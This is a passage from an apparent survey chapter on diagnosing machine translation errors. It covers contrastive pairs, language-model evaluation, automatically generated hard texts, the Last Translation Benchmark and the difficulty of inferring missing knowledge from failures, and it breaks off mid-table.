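Contrastive pairs still have advantages that are hard to get any other way. LingEval97 has 35,105 pairs for subject-verb agreement. If a system scores 93% on them, the margin of error from sampling is roughly 0.3 percentage points. With the 26 agreement sentences in the English–French challenge set, it would be about 10 points. Only a large set lets a tester break agreement scores down by the distance between subject and verb, as Sennrich did, and Tang and colleagues too. A tester can also run the same pairs on every new model, without needing judges or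 dropping items when time runs out.

The test also isolates the error. Sennrich's character-based system translated "the comedy show that taught us serious lessons" without a word for *taught*. A person checking agreement in that output would have no verb to judge, but the supplied pair always contains one.

But automatic corruption sometimes produces a grammatical sentence. German *sie* can mean "she" or "they", so changing the verb from singular to plural may change the meaning but leave the German correct, and only a comparison with the source can then show the error. All the systems scored lower on these pairs, at 87% to 90%. The method also works best for errors that need only a small edit. Changing a verb ending is easy, but making a fair pair for a construction like *manquer à* is much harder, because a mistake there affects the whole sentence.

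Yes-no judgments provide far fewer data points than contrastive pairs, but they are a better basis for claims about a system's errors because they assess translations it actually produced. Contrastive pairs are more useful for detecting small differences between similar models or finding possible weaknesses to investigate. Vamvas and Sennrich advise testers to support any conclusion about a model's knowledge with evidence from a more natural setting.

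The conversion that Post and Junczys-Dowmunt used is often a good compromise. It keeps the thousands of source sentences and needs only the outputs, so it also works on closed systems. It works better for pronouns than for vocabulary. On ContraWSD, their systems chose the right sense about 97% of the time but produced the expected word only 71% to 78% of the time, and some of the misses were probably acceptable synonyms.

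### Language models that translate

Contrastive scores can be even more misleading for language models. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) ran the German and French versions of ContraPro on models with downloadable weights. They measured both how well the models chose between given translations and how well they wrote their own. The antecedent was always in an earlier sentence, and the models saw the five preceding sentences with their correct translations. Choosing at random would score 33% for German and 50% for French.

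| Accuracy (%) | German, choosing | German, writing | French, choosing | French, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dedicated translation model | 60.4 | 56.2 | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 59.9 | 32.2 | 13.8 | 40.4 |
| TowerBase 7B | 50.8 | 28.9 | 88.1 | 36.3 |
| ALMA 13B | 58.5 | 35.5 | 9.8 | 34.4 |

In German, TowerInstruct matches the small dedicated model at choosing the correct translation but is far behind at writing one. The French scores for choosing make little sense as a measure of knowledge. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of 9.8% must come from a systematic preference unrelated to the antecedent. TowerBase scored even higher, 94.5%, without the earlier sentences. Mohammed and Niculae call such results surprising and consider the scores for writing more informative. They also warn that the models' training data may have included the test data.

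With closed models, a tester can put both translations in a prompt and ask which is right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) did this with 12 models and an older English–French set. For example, the pronoun for *river* must be *la* if the preceding text translates it as the feminine *rivière*, and *le* if it uses the masculine *fleuve*. The researchers presented every pair in both orders. With one prompt, Llama 3.2, a small model, scored 50% because it almost always picked the same position.

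GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the right pronoun 92% of the time, and 97% when prompted to reason step by step. The same instruction lowered the older GPT-4's accuracy from 95% to 88%. When the models wrote the French themselves, reasoning raised both models' BLEU scores by about four or five points. This comparison is rough because the choosing test had only 100 items and BLEU doesn't check the pronoun specifically, but here too the scores for choosing and writing didn't consistently change in the same direction.

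Asking a model to choose can also give different results from comparing probabilities. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tried both on 17 open models, using English sentences that differ only in emphasis, such as "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book". Small models did better when Pasternak compared probabilities, but several of the larger ones did much better when asked. Pasternak attributes this to models rarely writing such emphasis unprompted, which makes both versions improbable and the comparison noisy. Human-written translations cause similar trouble. Pasternak likens probabilities to producing language and prompted choices to understanding it. On that view, a prompted choice is a poor guide to what a model will write.

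Some researchers still use contrastive pairs for a different purpose, which is to test changes to the internals of open models. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) changed how individual parts of four language models attend to the context, and used contrastive accuracy to see whether each change helped. For some phenomena, they turned a test of written translations back into contrastive pairs. Such experiments need internal access anyway, and a quick automatic score is convenient when there are thousands of them.

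Language models could also help build the pairs by checking automatic corruptions, since checking thousands by hand is expensive. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines this for grammar tests in English and Quebec French, using pairs each judged by 12 to 20 people. The models doing the checking may share the preferences of the models under test. If pairs are discarded whenever the checking models' preference differs from the label, some valid pairs that language models get wrong will be lost, and a diagnosis needs those pairs most.

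## Searching for failures nobody predicted

Challenge sets, test suites and contrastive pairs all start from a list of expected failures, so they don't test for weaknesses that nobody suspects.

The alternative is to collect failures first and classify them afterwards. Annotators with an error taxonomy already do this for ordinary texts, but strong systems translate most of these with few serious mistakes, so annotators have to read a lot to find enough of them. Starting with unusually hard texts would be quicker, but they are difficult to find without deciding in advance what makes a text hard.

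Experts search for unexpected failures partly by trial and error. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025), seven practitioners thought aloud while trying to find a translation system's weaknesses. Several started with known trouble spots such as idioms, archaic expressions or song lyrics. All seven took some text from the internet and edited it by hand. When a small mistake appeared, six usually kept changing the same text to provoke a bigger one. Some gave up on an idea after one or two failed attempts, others after ten. Researchers have automated parts of this process by extracting suitable sentences from existing texts, searching the web, or having a program rewrite text.

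### Extracting sentences by their grammar

Choshen and Abend (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, automated the search for sentences but still chose most of the phenomena themselves. They studied words whose translation depends on a distant word. In "make the whole thing up", three words separate *make* from *up*, and a system that translates *make* independently of *up* will get the meaning wrong.

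Choshen and Abend ran a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, on 51,467 sentence pairs from translated books. A simple rule kept every source sentence in which the parser found at least one word between a verb and its particle. Similar rules found reflexive verbs and, in English, stranded prepositions. The particle rule alone produced 7,584 German sentences, compared with 108 sentences in total in the 2017 English–French challenge set. Parsers make mistakes, so they checked more than 260 sentences by hand, and 85% to 87% contained the phenomenon they were selected for.

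Their Transformer scored 9.0 BLEU on all the German–English book sentences and 7.5 on those with separated particles. Since anything in a sentence can lower its BLEU score, two annotators also checked whether the system had translated the separated words correctly. It had done so in 60% of cases where one word came between them, 54% where two did and 38% where five did.

Distance alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. Choshen and Abend also trained a Transformer on 18-word German sentences after scrambling the words of every sentence in the same way. Its BLEU score was 24.9, against 24.8 for normal word order. They concluded that the system could connect distant positions but hadn't learned the grammatical structure, in which the distance between related words varies from sentence to sentence.

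One of their sets was built without a list of constructions. A program matched each source word with its counterpart in the human translation, and they kept every sentence where the positions of some pair differed by five or more. For the books, this set had the lowest BLEU scores. But a sentence can also qualify because the human translator rephrased it freely, and BLEU then penalises a good literal translation.

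The 2019 pass rates are out of date. The method still produces thousands of examples with little effort, but except for the reordered sentences, someone has to think of each phenomenon before testing for it.

### Searching the web for hard topics

Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, searched by topic, with no assumptions about grammar. Their procedure has four steps:

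1. A language model divides five broad subjects, such as law and science, into ever narrower topics until there are about 3,000.
2. For a chosen topic, the model runs a Google search and extracts a short English passage from the results.
3. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 translate the passage into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores every translation from 0 to 100, and the passage's difficulty is 100 minus the average score.
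4. The program chooses the next topic and returns to step 2.

The fourth step makes the search practical by treating the choice among 3,000 topics as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. With a fixed probability ε, the program tries a topic it has never sampled. Otherwise, it takes another passage from the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, up to 25 passages per topic. After 4,500 passages, or 6% of what an exhaustive search would need, it had found ten topics almost as difficult as the true top ten.

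The hardest topic was "Prison vs. Jail", with a difficulty of 39.5, followed by leasehold estates (29.6) and reversions, a concept in property law (29.5). The hardest category of texts at WMT in 2025 had a difficulty of 17.3, with passages about five times as long. The top five topics were all legal, which is fairly unsurprising, but intuition doesn't always predict which topics are hard. Xu and colleagues mention that systems may cope well with Baroque music theory and fail on concrete masonry, which has its own specialised vocabulary.

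A language model then labelled the errors in translations of 250 of these passages, using MQM categories. Terminology accounted for 48% of the errors and accuracy for 42%, while grammar made up less than 2%. Xu and colleagues take this as an accurate picture of where strong systems still fail. That may go too far, because a search through thousands of specialist topics is bound to turn up specialist terms. "Prison vs. Jail" is also an odd case, because German normally uses *Gefängnis* for both, and even a human translator would have to improvise with an English text explaining the difference.

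What the search finds also depends on the metric that guides it. When Gemini guided the search, the topics it found had a Gemini difficulty of 23.6. When the trained metric MetricX replaced Gemini, the topics had a MetricX difficulty of 20.1 but a Gemini difficulty below 6. MetricX had apparently led the program to texts that MetricX scores badly, whether or not the translations were bad. Averaging the two metrics produced topics that were hard by both measures.

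### Rewriting a text until it breaks

The third approach imitates the experts who keep editing a text. In the MT-breaker method of Zouhar and colleagues, a language model receives an English text and its machine translation, and rewrites the English to make it harder to translate. The translation system translates the new version, and the language model receives the result and tries again. This repeats for ten rounds, and the program keeps the version whose translation scores worst on automatic metrics.

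The researchers started with 100 texts from WMT. They also had the language model write texts from scratch and revise them in the same way. Gemini models rated the translations and the naturalness of the English from 0 to 100.

| | Translation quality | Naturalness of the English |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 89.8 | 92.9 |
| Rewritten from an original | 67.5 | 82.7 |
| Written from scratch | 45.4 | 29.8 |

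Some of the rewrites are quite believable. A pilot's remark about practising "stalls and slow flight" became one about "stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes", where *attitudes* means the aircraft's orientation. Others are less useful, such as the one that turned "Heheh not one but three!" into "Heheh not one, two, but three!!!11!oneeleven".

Two studies from 2026 replace the prompting with optimisation. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) swaps individual words. It uses a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, and follows the model's gradients to find the replacements that should lower the prediction most. In the more aggressive version, these replacements first turn the text into nonsense, and a second phase makes it fluent again. The average score on xCOMET, a trained quality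 metric, fell from 0.93 to 0.82.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to do the rewriting. The model was rewarded when its rewrites lowered the estimated translation quality while staying grammatical and close to the original in meaning and length. On WMT 2025 texts, the average quality score dropped from 0.63 to 0.48.

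When training went on too long, the rewriter collapsed into repetition, and the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times. Before the collapse, the pairs it used most often included "low key", "real deal" and "dead set". These may point to a real weakness with informal fixed phrases. Unfortunately, Zogaj and colleagues didn't follow this up, though they mention that such patterns could reveal what systems handle badly.

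### Hard to translate, or just strange?

The obvious objection to generated texts is that nobody would write them. A system that fails on an unnatural sentence may still translate everything its users need well. Worse, the sentence may have no correct translation, in which case the failure is not evidence of what the system lacks.

The word-swapping study has good examples of this. Its method changed a polite customer-service phrase to "it was my cable to assist you today", and a small translation model rendered *cable* in Czech as "telegram". Kalikman and colleagues count this as a failure, but it's hard to say what a correct translation would be. In their human evaluation of the two-phase version, ratings fell much more for the English texts than for their translations. The English scored 2.4 out of 5 for grammar, down from 4.0 for the originals, and 2.8 for plausibility, down from 4.4,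 while the translations fell only from 3.8 to 3.4.

Professional translators also struggled with the MT-breaker texts. Their translations scored about as low as Gemini 2.5's, and annotators marked some of the texts written from scratch as untranslatable. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that the language model had learned from online discussions about what *human* translators find difficult. Starting from a real text helps, as the naturalness scores show, but the program still selects for a low score without checking whether a good translation exists.

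### How the Last Translation Benchmark works

A benchmark from September 2026 deals with this by leaving the search to people and requiring proof that a good translation is possible. The Last Translation Benchmark, by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), invites anyone who knows two languages to submit something that machines translate badly. (The name is a joke about how quickly other benchmarks become too easy.) Contributors work through these steps:

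1. Choose a source and a target language, write or find a text, and provide a correct translation.
2. Have up to ten systems translate the text, and look at what they got wrong.
3. Write one or more verification rules, each describing a condition that any correct translation must meet.
4. Let a language model check every translation against every rule. The contributor can submit the example only if the human translation passes all the rules and at least eight of the ten systems fail at least one.

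Another contributor who knows the languages then checks that an expert translator with the same input could pass, and that the errors are noticeable and serious. Ambiguous inputs are not allowed, so "We looked for a match" is unacceptable, but "We wanted to start a fire so we looked for a match" is fine.

In one example, the English source is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is *sestra*, which is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although the men's record makes clear that the nurses are men. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for medical workers. Under the rule, the translation must not use *sestra* or a similar word, because that would imply that the nurses are women.

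People rarely translate sentences like this one, but a Czech translator would have no trouble with it. The example also shows how a rule turns a vague complaint about quality into a yes-or-no question. The answer covers only that question, so a translation that called the two men plumbers would also pass.

The first release contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, submitted between May and September 1, 2026. The project had 307 contributors, and anyone with ten accepted examples could become a co-author. On average, a contributor made ten attempts before finding a valid example. About 95% of the examples are text, averaging 20 words, and the rest involve images, audio or video. Contributors could use language models for ideas, but reviewers typically rejected model-written submissions because they were too generic or missed the main difficulty.

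### Pass rates

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 text examples, selected mainly because they were especially difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing all the rules on 42% of the examples. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 32% and GPT-5.6 Luna with 19%, while 21 models scored 10% or less. Google Translate scored 1.6%. These figures don't include models released since September 2026.

Specialised translation models did no better than general ones. TranslateGemma passed 6.5% and HY-MT2 3.7%. The benchmark favours broad knowledge of slang, culture and regional usage, so a large general model probably has an advantage over a smaller one trained mostly on translations.

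The next table compares the pass rates with two other kinds of evaluation. Qwen 3.7 Plus, a language model from Alibaba, produced both automatic columns, first by checking the rules and then by giving each translation an overall score from 0 to 100. The last two columns show ratings by people fluent in both languages, who judged translations from a sample of 317 examples, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

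| | Passes all rules (%) | General judge | People, without rules | People, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 99.8 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9 | 87.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 15.0 | 82.8 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.7 | 91.6 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 9.4 | 81.3 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.2 | 82.2 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 1.6 | 66.0 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

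People rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations only about four points below the human ones without the rules, and 23 points below with them. Some annotators probably hadn't noticed the errors until they read the rules. Others may have noticed them but cared less than the contributor did. A translation that fails a rule can still be useful, and Gemini's score of 77 points is a better summary of how readers see its translations than its 42% pass rate.

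### Rules against general judges

The general judge rated the human translations lower than those of ten of the 29 models, and it gave its highest score to its own translations. Zouhar and colleagues explain why a judge might be so unreliable on these examples. A model that doesn't realise the nurses are men will write *sestry* (the plural) when it translates, and will see nothing wrong with *sestry* when it judges. With the rule in front of it, the same model only has to look for the word. (Models that see the rules before translating do far better as well.)

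To test how much the choice of judge matters, the researchers compared the rankings that different models produced. For any two rankings of the same systems,

agreement = 100 × (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Agreement between rankings is 100 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. When six language models each checked the rules in turn, their rankings had an average agreement of 87. When the same models acted as general judges, agreement was 72. Agreement among trained metrics and word-overlap metrics was only 35.

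Agreement with the human ratings was 90 for the rules and 35 for the judges, but this comparison rests on only 21 pairs, because people rated only the seven entries in the table. All six rule-checking models disagreed with the human ranking on the same single pair, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.7 Plus. More than half of the judges' disagreements involved the human translation, which GPT-5.4 Mini placed below even Google Translate. The rules were unlikely to misrank the human translation, since every human translation had to pass them to get into the benchmark. Without it, agreement recalculated from the published scores of the remaining six systems is about 87 for the rules and 60 for the judges, which is a smaller gap.

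The self-preference comparison is more convincing. Zouhar and colleagues measured how much higher each model ranked its own translations than the other models ranked them, as a percentage of the ranking's length.

| | As general judge (%) | When checking rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 27.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 19.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.7 | 8.5 |
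| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8.3 | −8.9 |

Five of the six models favoured themselves, but all five did this much less when they had rules to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked itself lower than the others did, with or without rules. Some self-preference remains because many rules still leave room for judgement. People can reasonably disagree about whether a translation "preserves the original intent of the joke", but not about whether it avoids the word *sestra*.

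The rules are also more useful for diagnosis than any general score, because a failed rule shows what the error is and which words are responsible. Nobody has to go back through the translations to find out what went wrong. However, someone has to write new rules for every text.

### What made the texts hard

Only after collecting the examples did the researchers classify them. Two linguists independently examined a subset and drew up categories for what makes the *source* difficult, unlike MQM, which describes faults in the translation. A language model then labelled all 3,456 examples. An example can have several labels, including one or more for the level of language involved:

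| Level | Labels |
|---|---|
| Words and meaning (lexical or semantic) | 3,122 |
| Meaning in context (pragmatic) | 1,385 |
| Word forms (morphological) | 441 |
| Writing system (orthographic) | 426 |
| Sentence structure (syntactic) | 393 |
| Sound (phonological) | 151 |

Lexical and semantic labels outnumber morphological and syntactic ones by nearly four to one. In the more detailed classification, the most common labels are metaphor (1,082), cultural references (986) and polysemy (946), followed by features of a particular dialect or variety (699). In young people's French, *mon pain* can mean "my crush", but several systems translated it as "my bread". In another example, a Korean shopkeeper politely addresses an elderly customer with a word that literally means "grandmother", and most systems translated it as if the customer were a relative.

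Other examples would probably not have occurred to the designer of a test suite. "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" is Italian for "How do you say *formaggio* in English?" Most models translated *formaggio* as well, giving "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. A Japanese post complained about "impression zombies", accounts that post spam to collect views. Most models translated the term word for word into Spanish, which would mean little to a reader who didn't know it.

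The 2017 challenge set had a very different balance, with well over half of its sentences testing word forms or sentence structure. For the strongest systems in major languages, grammar may now be more or less solved, leaving meaning as the main problem. But grammatical errors are also less likely to appear in the benchmark because 73% of its examples are translations *into* English, which has few endings to get wrong and so rules out errors like "Vous et lui pourrait". Contributors may also find it easier to think of slang and idioms than of awkward syntax, and a misunderstood idiom is easier to describe in a rule than a sentence that merely sounds foreign.

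The web search by Xu and colleagues provides some independent support. Grammar mistakes were also rare in its translations from English into Czech, German and Ukrainian, which all have many inflectional endings. However, its specialist topics made terminology errors more likely, so neither study settles how much grammar still matters. Verbal aspect and semantic roles still caused problems in DFKI's English–Russian test suite in 2025, so it would be premature to dismiss grammar.

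Zouhar and colleagues also tried translating examples into new target languages, which helps to separate problems with understanding the source from problems with expressing it. A Hindi idiom for a negligible difference refers to the difference between nineteen and twenty. Claude Haiku 4.5 translated it literally into both English and Czech, as one would expect if the problem was in understanding the Hindi.

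They had a language model adapt the rules and correct translations from 100 examples to five other target languages. About half of the results still met the benchmark's criteria, and human reviewers accepted 64% of those. Idioms, cultural references and misleading sentence structures usually carried over to the new languages, but rules about the original target language's grammar often didn't. For example, a rule about gender endings doesn't apply to Chinese.

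### Why the pass rates are not error rates

Contributors kept only texts on which at least eight of the ten systems failed, so those systems' average pass rate on the accepted examples can't be much above 20%, however good they are. Gemini's 42% therefore doesn't mean that it mistranslates 58% of what people give it. The differences between models are more informative, as is the poor performance of 19 models that contributors never saw. Even the differences need some care, because the selection works against the ten systems on the platform. Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and say that it doesn't estimate typical translation quality.

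Some of the examples are closer to puzzles than to translation. One calls for a German version of "Thr r nl 4 lft" that contains no vowels. Another begins with a bracketed note that gives the target language as Japanese, when the task is to translate everything, including the note, into French. Most language models followed the note, while Google Translate, which doesn't follow instructions, got it right. This reveals a weakness of prompted models, but not a lack of linguistic knowledge. The label for deliberately confusing inputs occurs only 118 times, so such puzzles probably don't affect the totals much.

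The label counts are approximate because a language model assigned most of the labels, and deciding whether an expression is a metaphor, slang or a cultural reference is often subjective. Like the error counts from a taxonomy, they can't be converted to failure rates, because the benchmark doesn't record how many metaphors, for example, contributors tried that the systems translated correctly.

A single example can't show why a system failed either. The sentence about the nurses may mean that systems ignore gender clues when translating into Czech, or only that they translate "nurse" as *sestra* by default.

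## From a recurring failure to missing knowledge

A tester who sees a system translate idiom after idiom word for word will want to conclude that it doesn't know them. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The system fails more often on sentences with the phenomenon than on similar sentences without it.
2. It fails repeatedly.
3. The input contains the information needed for a correct translation.
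4. Nothing else explains the failure.
5. Therefore, the system lacks the relevant knowledge.

Any of the four premises can be false. Even if they all seem true, the system may have the knowledge and not use it. The fourth premise should rule this out too, but doing so from translations alone is so hard that this possibility needs separate treatment.

### Sentences with and without the phenomenon

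A low score on sentences with idioms doesn't prove that the idioms are the problem, because those sentences may also be longer or contain many ambiguous words. Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*. They collected 2,000 English sentences with verbal idioms ("spill the beans"), 878 with verb-particle constructions ("give up") and 1,039 with light verb constructions, where the noun carries most of the meaning ("take a walk"). For comparison, they sampled 2,000 sentences with none of these expressions from the British National Corpus.

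Eight systems translated the sentences into seven languages, and two automatic metrics scored the results without reference translations. Idioms lowered the scores most and light verb constructions least. To allow for general difficulty, Liu and colleagues then fitted a linear regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × expression + β₂ × length + β₃ × polysemy + β₄ × complexity + error

Here *expression* is 1 if the sentence contains any of the three types and 0 otherwise. Polysemy is the average number of dictionary senses per content word, and complexity is the total distance between grammatically linked words. β₁ estimates how much an expression changes a sentence's score when the other three factors stay the same.

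On xCOMET, which runs from 0 to 1, a sentence of average difficulty without an expression scored 0.79. An expression lowered the score by 0.08, more than twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in sentence length.

The regression used 305,428 translations, but they come from only about 5,900 English sentences, so the published margins of error are too narrow. The effect is large enough that it would still be clear with wider margins. A bigger worry is that the four factors together explain only 6% of the variation in xCOMET scores, so unmeasured differences in topic or style could have a large influence. Comparing translations of two versions of one sentence, such as "She spilled the beans" and "She revealed the secret", would reduce those differences.

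Two further results support this conclusion. xCOMET also marks the words it treats as errors, which Liu and colleagues traced back to the English. In Google's translations, a marked error overlapped the idiom in 53% of the idiom sentences, though it would help to know how often errors fall on ordinary verbs for comparison. They also found that in WMT human ratings from 2017 to 2024, judges tended to rate the best systems lower on sentences with these expressions, but rated human translations about the same with or without them. So the judges were probably not just stricter about such sentences.

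Newer models have mostly lost this weakness, except on idioms. On a sample of 100 sentences per category, GPT-5.1 scored about as well on verb-particle and light verb constructions as on the comparison sentences, but idioms still lowered its average by 0.11. *Be My Cheese?* (2026), in which native speakers rated seven language models in 15 languages, also found that figurative language remains a weakness.

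That average of 0.11 covers very different results. GPT-5.1 lost 0.22 on idioms when translating into Czech and only 0.02 when translating into German. The English sentences were the same, so if the model had not understood the idioms, its German translations should have suffered too. It may have trouble expressing them in Czech, or xCOMET may score Czech idioms inaccurately. So even a carefully controlled comparison doesn't show which knowledge is missing.

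### Translating the same sentence again

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a bad translation once and a good one the next time. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) checked how much this randomness contributed to the failures of strong models. Their test sentences come from classic novels and contain culture-specific items such as proverbs, customs and units of measurement. A language-model judge, GPT-5-nano, scored each translation from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

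Each of the lowest-scoring cases was translated two more times to count how often all three translations scored 3 or less. "Contextual accuracy" is whether the item has the meaning the author intended, and "cultural adaptation" is whether it works for readers of the target language.

| All three translations poor (%) | Contextual accuracy | Cultural adaptation | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51 | 35 | 36 |
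| GPT-4o | 49 | 35 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 27 | 23 |
| Grok-4.1 | 42 | 19 | 36 |

For contextual accuracy, roughly half of the failures fit Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that they reflect systematic weaknesses and not just unlucky sampling. In the other half, at least one of the three translations scored 4 or more, which is adequate under the scoring guide. A model that produces an adequate translation on one try in three probably doesn't lack the knowledge, so a tester who had looked at only one bad output would have got the diagnosis wrong.

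Three tries are also too few to show that a model always fails. If it fails on an item with probability *q* each time, then after one failure the chance of two more is

q²

A share of 43% would result if the model failed on every hard item about two times in three, since 0.65² ≈ 0.43. It would also result if the model always failed on 43% of the items and had failed on the rest only by chance. Ten or twenty tries per item would distinguish the two cases.

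The judge, GPT-5-nano, also adds noise. When it scored translations a second time for contextual accuracy, the rank correlation with its earlier scores was only 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Some translations may therefore have crossed the threshold between scores of 3 and 4 without being any better.

The tester needs to try several quite different sentences, several times each. A model that fails on one sentence 20 times out of 20 may have trouble only with that sentence and its near-copies, like SYSTRAN in 1991. With beam search, a system normally returns the same translation every time, so the tester can vary only the sentences.

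### Whether the input contains the answer

The English sentence "I am happy" doesn't give the speaker's gender, which a translator needs to choose between *heureux* and *heureuse* in French. Suppose half the reference translations in a test use the feminine *heureuse*. A perfect translator who sees only the English will match the reference half the time, and so will a system that always writes *heureux*. When the source leaves a choice open, the highest expected score is the share of references that use the more common answer. A system that reaches this score may have complete command of French gender. It lacks the speaker's gender, which someone could supply, for example with a tag.

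The pronoun *you* raises the same problem. Vanmassenhove noticed that a neural English–French system always translated it as *vous* rather than the informal *tu*. This doesn't necessarily reveal a gap in the system's knowledge, because English doesn't mark the difference and *vous* is acceptable in most isolated sentences. *Vous* is a mistake only if something in the input, such as a parent scolding a toddler, calls for *tu*.

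A test of a grammatical phenomenon has to separate the sentences that determine the correct translation from those that leave it open. For example, French marks aspect in the past by using the *passé composé* for completed actions and the *imparfait* for ongoing ones. "He ran" can be translated as either "Il a couru" or "Il courait". "It exploded continuously" requires the *imparfait* because of the adverb, and "I owned a car for two years" requires the *passé composé* because the period has an end. Only the last two sentences can test whether a system uses clues to aspect.

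The tester can ask whether a competent human translator would know the answer from the same input, which includes earlier sentences only if the system received them.

Some errors can't be blamed on information missing from the source sentence. In a sentence about the clothing size that people "really wear", Google's system translated *they* first as *il* ("he") and then as *elle* ("she"), although both referred to the same person. The English doesn't specify the person's gender, but nothing in it suggests that the gender changes.

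### Rare words, odd tokens and unlucky searches

A system may also fail because a word is rare, which has little to do with the phenomenon being tested. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) mention a search for the Czech word for "kneecap" that found only one of its forms in 50,000 sentence pairs and needed 50 million pairs to find them all. A system that gets the ending of this word wrong may handle the same case correctly on hundreds of other nouns. Repeating the test with common words will show whether it does, which is why Isabelle and colleagues built their challenge set from such words.

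Tokenisation is harder to check. Belinkov and colleagues found that models working with single characters captured the structure of words better than models working with subwords, especially for rare and unknown words. So an error in a word's form may come from how the tokeniser split the word. If the tokeniser is public, the tester can check whether errors cluster on words that it splits badly. If it isn't, swapping in a synonym is a rough substitute for that check.

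The search may also have missed a translation that the model itself favoured. With score access, this is easy to test for a source sentence S. The search was at fault if

P(correct translation | S) > P(system's own output | S)

The opposite result proves much less. The experiments with contrastive pairs showed that a model can assign a human translation a very low probability just because of the translation's wording. If the service allows it, a tester who sees only the outputs can request several samples or change the decoding settings.

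### Deleting a single character or word

A tiny flaw in the source can ruin a translation. Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022), in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, trained character-based Transformers on United Nations documents in English and Chinese. They took the test sentences that a model translated well and deleted each character on its own, then each word. They inspected the translation by hand whenever a deletion lowered a sentence's BLEU score from above 0.5 to below 0.1.

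"Maternal breastfeeding" without its first letter became a Chinese phrase about raising funds for UN peacekeeping. "Residential institutions: services for children", also without its first letter, lost the institutions altogether. When the missing character was the space in "Peace Action", the model didn't translate at all, but wrote "Christian Peaction Groups" in English. (A plain mix-up, such as "occupational ethics" for "occupational heath", didn't count as severe.)

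The model translated the intact phrase well, but a tester who saw only the peacekeeping translation might think it had never learned the word *breastfeeding*. It therefore makes sense to check the source for typos and repeat the test with a clean copy before making a diagnosis.

However, such fragility can't explain a recurring failure. Deleting a word caused severe errors in 0.11% to 0.32% of cases, depending on the language direction and the amount of training data, and deleting a character did so in 0.007% to 0.12%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the BLEU filter could miss some errors, but they would still be far too low to account for trouble with half of all idioms. The models were also small, dated from 2022 and were trained on a narrow set of UN documents, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

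The model had learned to copy English from its training data, where foreign names were often left in English on the Chinese side. Shi and colleagues removed the sentence pairs with English letters on the Chinese side, about 17% of a million, and retrained the model. The copying stopped in the character-deletion test, and overall BLEU hardly changed. Someone who saw only the outputs would have guessed that the model lacked vocabulary, and proving the actual cause required access to the training data.

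A tester can rule out only the explanations they think of, and most people would not readily think of untranslated names in UN documents. The fourth premise is therefore always provisional.

### An experiment on aspect

Vanmassenhove tested directly whether a translation model can have information that it doesn't use. The experiment was about the choice between the two French past tenses and the equivalent choice in Spanish.

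Vanmassenhove trained English–French and English–Spanish encoder-decoder networks on three million pairs of film subtitles, then ran the experiment in four steps:

1. Collect other subtitles with an English simple past verb, keeping only sentences of up to ten tokens.
2. Label each English sentence as *perfective* or *imperfective* according to the tense in its human translation.
3. Run 40,000 of these sentences through the encoder and save the vector it computes for each.
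4. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector alone.

The classifier was a logistic regression. For a sentence vector **v**, it computes

P(perfective | **v**) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**w**·**v** + b)))

where **w** contains one weight for each number in the vector and b is a constant. Training adjusts only **w** and b, and leaves the translation model as it was.

Some English verbs nearly always take the same tense in French. *Jumped* is almost always perfective, while *lived* can easily be perfective or imperfective. Vanmassenhove therefore made four test sets of 2,000 sentences, three of which leave out verbs that take one tense much more often than the other. The baseline is the score for always guessing the more common tense in the set.

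| Accuracy (%) | French, classifier | French, baseline | Spanish, classifier | Spanish, baseline |
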